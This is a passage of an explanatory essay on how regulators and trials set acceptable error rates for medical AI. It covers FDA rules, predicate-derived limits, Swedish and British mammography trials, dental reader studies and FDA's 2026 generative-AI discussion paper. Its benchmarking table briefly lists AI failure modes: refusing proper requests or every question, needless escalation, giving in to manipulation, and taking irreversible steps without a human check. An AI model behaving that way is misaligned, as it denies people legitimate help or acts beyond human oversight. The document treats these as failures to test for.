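Monitoring after sale could reveal such problems, though slowly, because FDA's suggested timetable gives companies three years to finish enrolling patients. The rule does not cover products for laypeople, and as of March 2026 FDA had not authorised any app that gives laypeople diagnostic information about skin lesions.

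### Limits borrowed from older products

Most special controls do not specify every performance threshold, so manufacturers look to earlier products. *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria* (Shrestha, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of this process. Yujan Shrestha is a partner at Innolitics, a consultancy that promises clients a finished FDA submission in three months. He writes that the manufacturer is responsible for setting the minimum performance its product must reach. If the minimum is too high, the product may fail its own test, and if it is too low, FDA may ask for a higher one and delay clearance.

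He advises starting with a reasonable guess, such as 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, then looking for evidence to justify it. He ranks special controls as the strongest support, followed by the public summary of the predicate, with expert opinion last. If the summary gives the predicate's result but not its limit, he suggests subtracting 0.1 from the result and rounding to the nearest 0.05. A predicate with 91% sensitivity would thus give the new product a limit of 80%.

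This reverses the reasoning behind the cost rule, which starts with the harm each error does and derives a number from it. Shrestha also recommends refining the guess as evidence comes in. That is harmless if the evidence comes from the literature, but if it includes the product's own test results, the limit is no longer an independent test of the product.

Shrestha used a language model to extract data from the public summaries of 784 AI products and checked a sample by hand. The median limit was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and the median results were 89.6% and 92.5%, respectively. Where a summary gave both a limit and a result, the result was typically about 11 percentage points higher. The FDA authorized all of these products, so the gap does not show how often products fail.

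The summaries report results much more often than limits. Shrestha found 6,396 results but only 2,217 limits, and 111 of the 784 summaries contained neither. The share of products with a published limit is harder to work out because some radiotherapy products, which outline many organs on a scan, had more than 100 limits each. Without the limit, a reader can't tell how much worse a product could have done and still passed.

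Limits can also drift when companies copy them from earlier products. Suppose the first product achieves 90% sensitivity, so a second company sets its limit at 80% and its product passes with 82%. If a third company uses the second product as its predicate, Shrestha's rule gives it a limit of 70%. The third product could then miss 30% of cases, three times as many as the first, even though each product is close to the one before it.

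It is less clear whether this happens in practice. If new products usually beat their limits by about 11 points, subtracting 10 from each result keeps the next limit roughly where it was. Limits drift down only if companies choose weak predicates and FDA reviewers accept them. Shrestha pools products of different types and years, so his data cannot settle the question. A number in a regulation would prevent drift below that number. For example, a new glucose monitor has to meet the 85% limit for low readings no matter how its predicate performed.

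A product's error rates can also change after clearance if the manufacturer retrains the AI or moves the cut-off. For skin devices, FDA expects such changes to need a new 510(k), unless they follow a plan for future changes that FDA has already cleared.

### Law without a number

Some rules specify how a manufacturer should assess risk but not how much risk is acceptable. The main example is ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares each risk with criteria it has set. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the design or adds safeguards, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. DermaSensor's developers followed the 2019 edition for their software.

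For a diagnostic AI, this means combining the error rate from a trial with an estimate of what happens after an error. A missed melanoma does less harm if the patient comes back in three months than if nobody looks at the mole again. The standard requires the manufacturer to document this reasoning, but two manufacturers could follow it properly and set different limits for the same kind of product.

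The European Union's AI Act also sets no numeric threshold for accuracy. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions must include that level. A single percentage would hardly suit a law that covers both hiring software and medical AI. Publishing the figure helps buyers compare medical products, provided the companies tested them on similar patients.

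### The argument over fixed numbers

The first argument for putting a number in the rule is that manufacturers would otherwise choose it themselves. They have a financial interest in passing, and the public may never find out what limit they set. A fixed minimum is visible, applies equally to competitors and does not fall because a weak product reached the market first. It also protects patients when the device is compared with something that performs poorly. The device in Harris's example, which caught 60% of cancers when doctors caught 50%, would pass a rule that required only an improvement on doctors but fail a minimum of 90%.

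Many commenters on FDA's skin rule objected that no single set of figures suits every device and use. FDA partly agreed, which is why the 90% requirement has an exception and specificity has no minimum. Numbers in a regulation are also slow to change. FDA proposed the skin rule in June 2022 and issued the final order in March 2026, and AI products can change a great deal in that time.

Fixed limits suit glucose monitors because a laboratory can measure glucose precisely, with a method that traces back to a recognised standard. Skin cancer diagnosis has no equivalent method. Chen's slides cite a study in which local pathologists, reading biopsies under a microscope, identified only 84.9% of the lesions that an expert panel had classed as positive. A device could therefore pass or fail a 90% limit depending on whose reading is treated as correct. The choice of harmless lesions also matters,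 because easy ones raise the measured specificity. FDA asks manufacturers to justify both choices, so they still have some influence over how hard a limit is to reach, even when the regulation sets the number.

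## Using clinicians' own error rate as the standard

The skin cancer panel preferred comparing the AI with doctors over setting a fixed percentage, and many trials of medical AI also use such a comparison. Someone still has to decide which clinicians to compare the AI with and how much worse than them it may be.

### What "not much worse" means

No trial can show that two error rates are exactly equal. Statisticians test for non-inferiority instead, and they begin by choosing a margin, which is how much worse than existing practice the new method may be. Let e_AI be the true error rate with AI, e_C the clinicians' true error rate and M the margin. The null hypothesis is that the AI is worse by at least the margin:

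e_AI − e_C ≥ M

The AI passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate minus the clinicians' error rate is below the allowed margin, M. An AI whose error rate is higher than the clinicians' by exactly M then has about a 2.5% chance of passing.

Suppose clinicians miss 20% of cancers and the margin is 5 percentage points. Three imaginary trials, each with equal numbers of cancers in the two groups, might turn out like this:

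| Cancers per group | Clinicians miss | AI misses | Difference in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 (−11 to +11) | Fail |
| 1,000 | 200 | 210 | +1 (−2.5 to +4.5) | Pass |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,200 | +2 (+0.9 to +3.1) | Pass |

In the smallest trial, the AI matches the clinicians exactly but still fails, because there is too little data to rule out that it is much worse. A company could truthfully report "no significant difference" from this trial, but that would be weak evidence that the AI is as good as the clinicians. In the largest trial, the AI passes even though it is clearly worse than the clinicians. The margin matters as much as the result, because non-inferiority means only that the AI is not worse by more than that margin.

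### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Because radiologists are scarce, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could spare them most of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists.

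In the procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 (92% of the total), and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists made every decision about calling a woman back for more tests. They could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or above. Each radiologist rolled a die to choose which group's images to read in a session.

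The researchers counted interval cancers because they could not biopsy 100,000 mostly healthy women to find the cancers the radiologists had missed. Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. Only some were visible at screening. As a group, they have a worse outlook than cancers found by screening.

AI-supported screening would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. Lång and colleagues say they chose 20% by considering interval cancers together with radiologists' workload, but do not show how they arrived at that figure. A 20% increase over the control group's rate would be about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. In the trial, AI saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women. At the limit, the margin therefore allows one more interval cancer for about every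 2,600 readings saved, which is about 52 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

Interval cancers take two years to count, so the researchers also set a fixed minimum detection rate to use until then. They could stop the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. After 80,000 women had been screened, AI-supported screening was finding 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for double reading, and the trial continued.

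The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table also includes the number of readings from the first 80,000 women.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
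| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings (first 80,000 women) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because the upper bound was below the limit of 1.20. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the bound above that limit.

The test is harder to pass than "up to 20% worse" sounds, because interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size measures their rate imprecisely. To pass, the AI group needed about 10% fewer of them than the control group. If AI-supported screening had been exactly as good as double reading, it would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of passing.

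The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data suggest a 12% fall but are also compatible with an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, is therefore right about sensitivity, where the rise was statistically significant, but not about interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, though the panel still expects AI to have a role in screening.

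The higher sensitivity may also reflect some overdiagnosis. According to the panel, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading found 5.0, a difference of about 75 cancers in the AI group. That group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some were surely worth finding early, but others may never have harmed the woman, and treating those does her no good. The panel leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Later screening rounds should help to settle this, since early detection ought to leave fewer cancers to find next time.

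The MASAI result also comes from one hospital unit, one make of mammography machine, mostly experienced radiologists and one version of the software. A Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the version used in MASAI. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update looks harmless and perhaps helpful, but nobody has tested it in a trial like MASAI.

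### What screening programmes decided

Many Swedish regions had started using AI-supported mammography by the time the MASAI trial's final results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In May 2025, more than half a year before the interval cancer rates were published, Sjödin (2025) listed at least six regions that were going to introduce it. The regions had evidence that AI-supported screening found more cancers with much less reading, but they did not yet have the comparison of interval cancer rates, which MASAI's researchers had chosen in advance as the test of success.

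Britain has been slower, despite encouraging results of its own. *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (Digital Health, 2026) describes a study of mammograms from 125,000 women in which Google's AI found more cancers than human readers did and raised fewer false alarms. But a review of existing mammograms cannot show what radiologists will do once the AI's opinion affects a real patient.

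In November 2026, researchers began EDITH, a randomised trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening that is to include nearly 700,000 women. The National Health Service will change its screening only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice, according to a Cambridge University statement reported by Xinhua (张, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*).

EDITH has different limits from MASAI. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes using AI either to replace the second reader or to decide which examinations need two readers. Each use must find more cancers than double reading does and may cause at most 2 additional callbacks per 1,000 women. The researchers agreed on the callback margin with representatives of patients and the public.

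The results from MASAI's first 80,000 women would not have met that margin. AI-supported screening added about 1 callback per 1,000 women, but by an ordinary calculation the upper confidence bound was about 3 per 1,000. EDITH is much larger, so it can measure the difference more precisely.

The trial's target is to find one more cancer per 1,000 women, roughly the gain MASAI had found at its interim analysis. The registration includes this target in the null hypothesis, so the trial would have to show that the true gain is at least one. Taken literally, that is very demanding, because a system with a true gain of exactly one would nearly always fail. The researchers may have meant the figure mainly for calculating the sample size, like the 85% in the IDx-DR trial.

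The AI cannot read some mammograms, for instance because of breast implants. Two people will read those, but the researchers will still count the women in the AI group. This fairly reflects how the service would run, but it also makes the two groups more alike, so the callback limit is easier to meet and the detection target is harder to meet.

The first conclusions will come before anyone can count interval cancers, which will take at least three more years. The NHS will then face the same choice as the Swedish regions, but with evidence from a much larger trial.

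### The same clinicians with and without AI

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so most manufacturers run reader studies instead. In a reader study, clinicians read a set of stored images with and without the AI's help, and researchers compare both sets of answers with a reference standard. Each clinician serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between clinicians matter less.

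Overjet, a dental software company, compared dentists' X-ray readings with and without its product that marks periapical radiolucencies, dark areas around the root of a tooth that can be a sign of infection. Innolitics (2023) reproduces the company's summary and FDA's clearance letter (K231678). Nineteen dentists read 379 X-rays, about half of which showed a lesion. Each dentist saw half of the images with the AI's marks and half without. After four weeks, long enough to forget most of them, they read the same images again with the halves swapped. Three root canal specialists had agreed on the correct answers.

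With the AI, the dentists' average sensitivity rose by 13.6 percentage points, while their specificity fell by 7.1, from 83.2% to 76.1%.

The company had chosen the area under the curve (AUC) as its main test, rather than sensitivity or specificity. The AUC is the chance that a dentist rates a randomly chosen image with a lesion as more suspicious than one without. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC rose by 0.048, with a confidence interval well above zero. Dentists who simply flagged more of everything would also have higher sensitivity and lower specificity, but their AUC would stay the same, so the increase shows that these dentists got better at telling the images apart.

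What the AUC cannot do is show whether they ended up at a sensible balance between misses and false alarms. That depends on how common the lesions are:

| Per 1,000 images | Extra lesions caught | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Half have a lesion, as in the study | 68 | 36 |
| One in ten has a lesion | 14 | 64 |

In the study, the AI added about two correct findings for each new false alarm. If one image in ten shows a lesion, it would add about 4.7 false alarms for each additional lesion found, so using it is worthwhile only if missing a lesion is at least 4.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss might well be that much worse, but this depends largely on whether a false alarm usually leads to a second look at the X-ray or to an unnecessary root canal.

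Overjet chose a main measure that does not fix the balance between sensitivity and specificity, so in practice the dentists set it through how they responded to the marks on each image. FDA's regulation for this type of product requires proof that it "improves reader performance" but lets the manufacturer use any appropriate measure of accuracy and sets no minimum for specificity. FDA found the product substantially equivalent to two older ones. Overjet calls the loss of specificity slight but gives no reason to think the trade worthwhile. FDA's reviewers may have privately considered whether the trade was acceptable, but the published documents contain no such judgement, and patients seem to have had no say.

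The AI alone had a specificity of about 82% on a larger set of images. Dentists had a specificity of 83% without AI and 76% with it. The image sets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but this is what one would expect if dentists kept their own false alarms and added some of the AI's. An AI that matches clinicians when tested alone can still lead them to raise more false alarms when they use it.

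### Which clinicians

When an AI is compared with clinicians, the standard it must meet depends on how accurate those clinicians are. In the three studies of ophthalmologists that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy was 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. If an AI were allowed to fall up to 5 points short of the specialists, it would need to show a sensitivity above 28%, 29% or 68%, depending on which study the manufacturer picked. A system that missed 60% of patients with the disease would still have a higher sensitivity than the specialists in two of the three studies.

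MASAI used reading by two radiologists as its standard, which is stricter than reading by one. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A country that uses one radiologist per mammogram could run its trial just as honestly and accept a worse AI system.

The standard can also loosen over time, as it can when companies copy limits from older products. If each new version is allowed to be 20% worse than the last, three successive versions could raise interval cancers by 73%. Keeping a human control group prevents this, but a hospital that has adopted AI may have few radiologists who still regularly work without it.

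A bigger problem with human baselines lately is that AI can far exceed them. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) tested an AI system and generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, even with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

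Generalists working alone are a weak comparator for very hard cases, since a hospital would normally bring in specialists. Still, a product that was right on 36% of those cases would match the physicians and could pass a non-inferiority trial, while making nearly four times as many errors as Microsoft's system. Matching a clinician made sense as a minimum when the alternative to the product was a clinician, but a hospital that could use a better AI should compare the product with that AI.

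### Equal or stricter

Some people will accept AI only if it does better than humans. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, surveyed the staff of a Copenhagen radiology department after an AI system for knee osteoarthritis had misclassified its first patient there. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

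The Copenhagen answers come from one department and concern one low-risk product, and patients might answer differently. But the staff wanted AI to make about 40% fewer errors than humans, whereas the non-inferiority margin in MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. If MASAI had required a 40% reduction, AI-supported screening would have clearly failed, because even the most favourable end of its confidence interval was a 35% reduction.

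The case for an equal standard is that a missed cancer does the same harm whoever misses it. With the Copenhagen figures, a 6.8% limit would keep a hypothetical AI that is wrong 9% of the time out of a hospital whose staff are wrong 11.3% of the time. The patients would get 23 more errors per 1,000 as a result. Excluding the AI does more harm where the alternative is no examination at all, as for the many people with diabetes who never get their eyes checked.

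I think it would be a mistake to dismiss the stricter view as prejudice, though.

An AI with the same error rate as a radiologist can be a better or worse second reader than that radiologist, depending on how much its errors overlap with the first reader's. Suppose the first reader misses 25% of cancers. A second reader who also misses 25%, but independently, would reduce the share missed by both to about 6%, while one who misses exactly the same cancers would leave it at 25%. Copies of one AI system also make the same mistakes at every hospital that uses it, whereas radiologists at different hospitals make different ones.

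A lower error limit for the AI alone is a crude way to guard against the AI and radiologists missing the same cancers, because it does not measure how often that happens. The MASAI and EDITH trials handle this better by testing radiologists and the AI together and counting the cancers that the whole process misses.

Trial results may also overstate how well AI will work in the long run. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may start to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe. The radiologists in MASAI knew they were in a trial, and someone who has read thousands of low-risk mammograms alone may look less carefully. A stricter limit at the start would leave some room for this decline, but a hospital could detect it only by continuing to count interval cancers after the trial.

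## Proposed competency tests for generative AI in medicine

The products discussed so far answer narrow questions, such as whether a retina shows disease. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, can respond to almost anything a patient or doctor types. A man might write that his chest has felt tight since lunch and ask whether to take his usual heartburn tablets. The AI could correctly tell him to go to hospital but get the dose wrong and invent a drug interaction. Sensitivity and specificity do not capture a partly correct reply like this, because they count each answer as either right or wrong.

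An evaluator can still count misses and false alarms for one decision, such as whether the reply told him to seek emergency care, but this leaves the rest of the reply unmeasured. Nobody can list everything patients might ask, and the man's next message depends on what the software tells him. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, quotes FDA's view that methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit this kind of software.

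FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for its advisers, also points out that the same question can get different answers on different days. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions once, and both get 100 wrong. One system may always fail on the same 100 questions, say those about pregnancy, and its manufacturer could block that topic. The other may have a 10% chance of failing on any question, so blocking topics would not help. Testers have to ask each question several times to tell the two systems apart.

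### What FDA published

On 18 August 2026, FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not change policy or specify what evidence companies should submit. FDA leaves open whether existing law allows it to do what the paper describes.

FDA's main idea is to assess generative AI roughly as medicine assesses doctors. Examiners sample a medical student's knowledge and skills rather than testing her on every patient she might meet. Senior doctors then supervise her early practice, and further checks follow during her career. What FDA calls a competency-based approach would start with benchmarking, meaning standardised tests that involve no patient care, followed by clinical confirmation under realistic conditions and monitoring after sale.

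The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. The objection has some force, because examiners have long experience of inferring a doctor's other abilities from a good exam result and much less experience of doing so with software.

### Ranking functions by risk

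How much evidence a product needs would depend on its place on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, through directing someone to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists several of FDA's examples, which fit on the grid roughly like this:

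| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust background insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as neutral information. FDA would also assess the whole conversation, because one that begins with general facts can end with an instruction. The same output may pose more risk to patients than to professionals because patients are less able to tell when it is wrong.

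The Chamber does not accept that last point as a general rule. It argues that a tool that gives a patient questions for her next appointment is much safer than one that tells her to change her medication today. It also warns that if requirements jump at a boundary on the grid, companies will design products to stay just on the easier side. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

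The grid doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so someone still has to choose one. In Lenz (2026), *Regulating a Moving Target*, a device regulation specialist compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard, treating the software's independence as the equivalent of the probability of harm. But independence mainly affects whether anyone catches an error, not how often the software makes one. If supervising doctors catch nine in ten wrong prescriptions, software acting alone would need a tenth of the error rate to do no more harm. The grid therefore helps show which products need a stricter limit.

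### Ten things to test

The FDA proposes ten benchmarking elements in four groups. A manufacturer would use those relevant to its product. The last applies only to agentic systems, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

| Group | Element | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | False reassurance, slow escalation, needless escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving in to manipulation, drifting off task, refusing proper requests |
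| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Sounding confident about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Missing a drug interaction |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Settling on a diagnosis before asking enough |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Wrong dose for the patient's weight or kidney function |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Wording the patient can't follow, or that pressures her |
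| Generalisability | Consistency | A different answer when the user rewords the question |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse answers for some dialects or literacy levels |
| Agentic | Planning and using tools | Taking an irreversible step without a human check |

FDA would count it as a failure if software sent every user to hospital, even though it would never miss a heart attack, or refused every question, even though it would never give wrong advice. The cost rule determines how heavily to count these failures. If 20 of every 1,000 people who describe chest symptoms need emergency care, sending everyone to hospital means 980 unnecessary trips. That is better than sending nobody only if a missed emergency is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Many people would accept that ratio for a heart attack but not for a rash.

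Ten elements also produce ten scores, which are hard to combine. An average would let good communication make up for missed emergencies. Requiring a pass on every element avoids this, but a good product with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass all of them only 35% of the time. Companies would then have to run larger tests or argue for lower pass marks.

FDA has not proposed any pass marks. Lenz points out that acceptance criteria should come from a written specification of what the device must do, and that FDA does not discuss how to write one for software whose answers vary. She suggests addressing this question before discussing test methods. The lack of guidance on specifications is the proposal's biggest gap for anyone trying to set an acceptable error rate.

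FDA also lists three weaknesses of public benchmarks: the model may have seen the answers in training, most products may already score near the maximum, and the questions may not resemble those of real patients. It asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret and run some of the assessments. A shared test would let reviewers compare products, which they cannot do when each manufacturer designs its own. However, companies would have a strong incentive to tune their products to the shared test.

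### The product and the model inside it

Many manufacturers will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often comes from another company. FDA would test the final device as patients or clinicians will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, explains that a model's own benchmark results would seldom be enough, because the instructions a manufacturer gives the model, the documents it can look up, the filters on its answers and the screen design can all change how the product performs. A high score on a medical exam may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an app performs when it uses the same model with different instructions.

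Manufacturers that build a device on another company's model may know little about how the model works or when it will change. FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would confidentially describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. A device manufacturer could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not count as approval of the model for any use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device works.

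Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a drug company that buys its gel capsules from a supplier. The supplier can show FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. The commitment to announce updates matters most for error rates, because a change to the model could make a product less accurate even if its manufacturer changed nothing.

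### From stored cases to live patients

Benchmarks cannot show how real people will use a product, so FDA describes five forms of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on real inputs from past patients. Stored records can't answer a follow-up question, so this suits a device that summarises notes better than one that interviews people.
2. In shadow deployment, the device works alongside normal care but nobody treating the patient sees its output. This tests it on current cases without showing how anyone would respond to its advice.
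3. Standardised patients are trained actors who can hold a full conversation, though only about the illnesses in their scripts.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from.
5. A prospective study follows patients as the device is used, sometimes with random assignment, and can measure what happens to them.

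FDA might not require a prospective study for every device. It also asks how large these studies should be, which is hard to decide when serious errors are rare. If a device completes 300 test conversations with no harmful errors, the upper 95% confidence bound on its harmful error rate is still about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations with no harmful errors. If only 1 conversation in 100 involves an emergency, those 3,000 would include about 30 emergencies, far too few to show that the device rarely misses one. Testers can add more emergencies, as the IDx-DR researchers recruited more high-risk patients, but then the results no longer reflect the ordinary mix of users.

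### Who marks the answers

FDA wants the judges who decide whether each answer is acceptable to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and would apply the same requirement to a language model used as a judge. The consultancy Innolitics has campaigned for such automated judges. In an article, it suggests that experts could mark 1,000 of 10,000 reports by hand and use them to train a model that marks the rest.

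Using an AI model to judge the device's answers saves a great deal of work, but when the device's error rate is low, even a small error rate in the judge can badly distort the result. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful and the judge is right 95% of the time about both harmful and harmless answers. It will flag 95 harmful answers and 495 harmless ones, which suggests an error rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. Doctors could recheck the 590 flagged answers instead of reading all 10,000, but they would miss the 5 harmful answers that the judge passed. There could be many more of these if the judge and the device had learned the same mistakes from similar training data, which can happen even when the judge is independent of the manufacturer.

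The judges also need a standard for questions with no single correct answer. FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The panel will usually be the stricter standard, since its members can correct each other's mistakes. Unless the test counts serious errors separately, a device could match the median clinician and still occasionally make bizarre errors that hardly any clinician would.

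FDA also asks whether some devices should be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. This comparison could justify a fairly weak product for people who cannot see a doctor, but the same product would do harm if people who can see a doctor used it instead of seeing one.

### What FDA has already cleared

Reports conflict on whether any generative AI device has passed FDA review. After the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none enabled by generative AI. But Innolitics reports that on 23 December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 and described the product as the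 first medical software to use patient-facing large language models.

Separating the conversation from the dose calculation removes most of the conflict. UpDoc lets patients report their blood glucose and symptoms by voice or text, while a separate part of the software calculates the insulin dose from a treatment plan set by the patient's clinician. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions language models or generative AI. It requires future versions to keep the dosing "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. FDA's 2024 background paper defined a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and an official could reasonably decide that UpDoc falls outside that definition.

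But the conversation can still affect the dose. If the software recorded a spoken "115" as "150", even a perfectly reliable formula would use the wrong number. FDA's summary marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "not applicable". It describes software testing and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but does not report how often the conversational part records something wrongly. UpDoc contains a language model, according to the company, but its clearance sets no standard for how often such a model may be wrong.

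### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

The most important question in the discussion paper is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any major change, independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and statistical checks could be used to look for declining performance.

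Innolitics argues for trading studies before sale for monitoring afterward. A study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring covers the version people use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm has proposed rerunning tests every night to detect unannounced changes to the underlying model. It builds such testing systems and so stands to gain from the change, but its argument about changing models is good, because a trial of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

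Heavy requirements before sale can also lead companies to avoid regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in healthcare are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. Meanwhile, patients seek medical advice from general chatbots, which the FDA does not currently oversee.

The main drawback is that patients are exposed to errors while the evidence is being collected. Suppose a product gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. A test of 300 conversations before sale would have about a 74% chance of finding no harmful answers. If patients then have 100,000 conversations with it each month, about 100 of those will include a harmful answer. Clinicians who review 500 random conversations a month would have only a 39% chance of seeing even one of them. Reviewing riskier conversations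 more often and following up complaints would help.

Some errors will escape even careful reviewers. If the software tells a patient with vague symptoms to stay at home, the transcript may look sensible, and the reviewer may never learn that the patient had a heart attack the next day. The Swedish breast screening trial addressed this problem by waiting two years to count the cancers that appeared after a clear result. Nightly tests would not help because they track changes in the software's answers to a fixed set of questions, not what happened to patients.

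Monitoring also protects patients only if somebody has to act on it. FDA mentions setting performance thresholds in advance, but a threshold needs a consequence, such as suspending the product when errors exceed it. Lenz thinks the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers. Without them, FDA could stop requiring evidence before sale and have no reliable way to get it later. She adds that FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

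The FDA is already trying something close to the trade in a pilot called TEMPO. Participating companies can collect data from real use without first meeting the usual requirements for authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

The trade is easiest to defend where errors are mild, quickly noticed and correctable. Advice on poison ivy fits that description much better than treatment for a stroke. FDA could use the grid to decide where to allow the trade, but has not said that it would.

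### The response so far

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The comments gave conflicting advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and other care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider developers best placed to evaluate their own products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, broadly agrees, but told MedTech Dive that in her experience vendors do not always keep their products working well. She welcomed the emphasis on monitoring, but that does not mean she would accept weaker evidence before sale in exchange for it.

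An earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices suggests that it may be hard to secure firm duties after sale in exchange for lighter testing before it. MedTech Dive reported that patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, while industry groups opposed universal requirements and wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules. If companies win lighter testing and also avoid firm duties after sale, patients will have less protection than they have now.

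Lawyers have also raised doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, states license doctors, and calling the assessment a competency test makes the overlap with state licensing more obvious.

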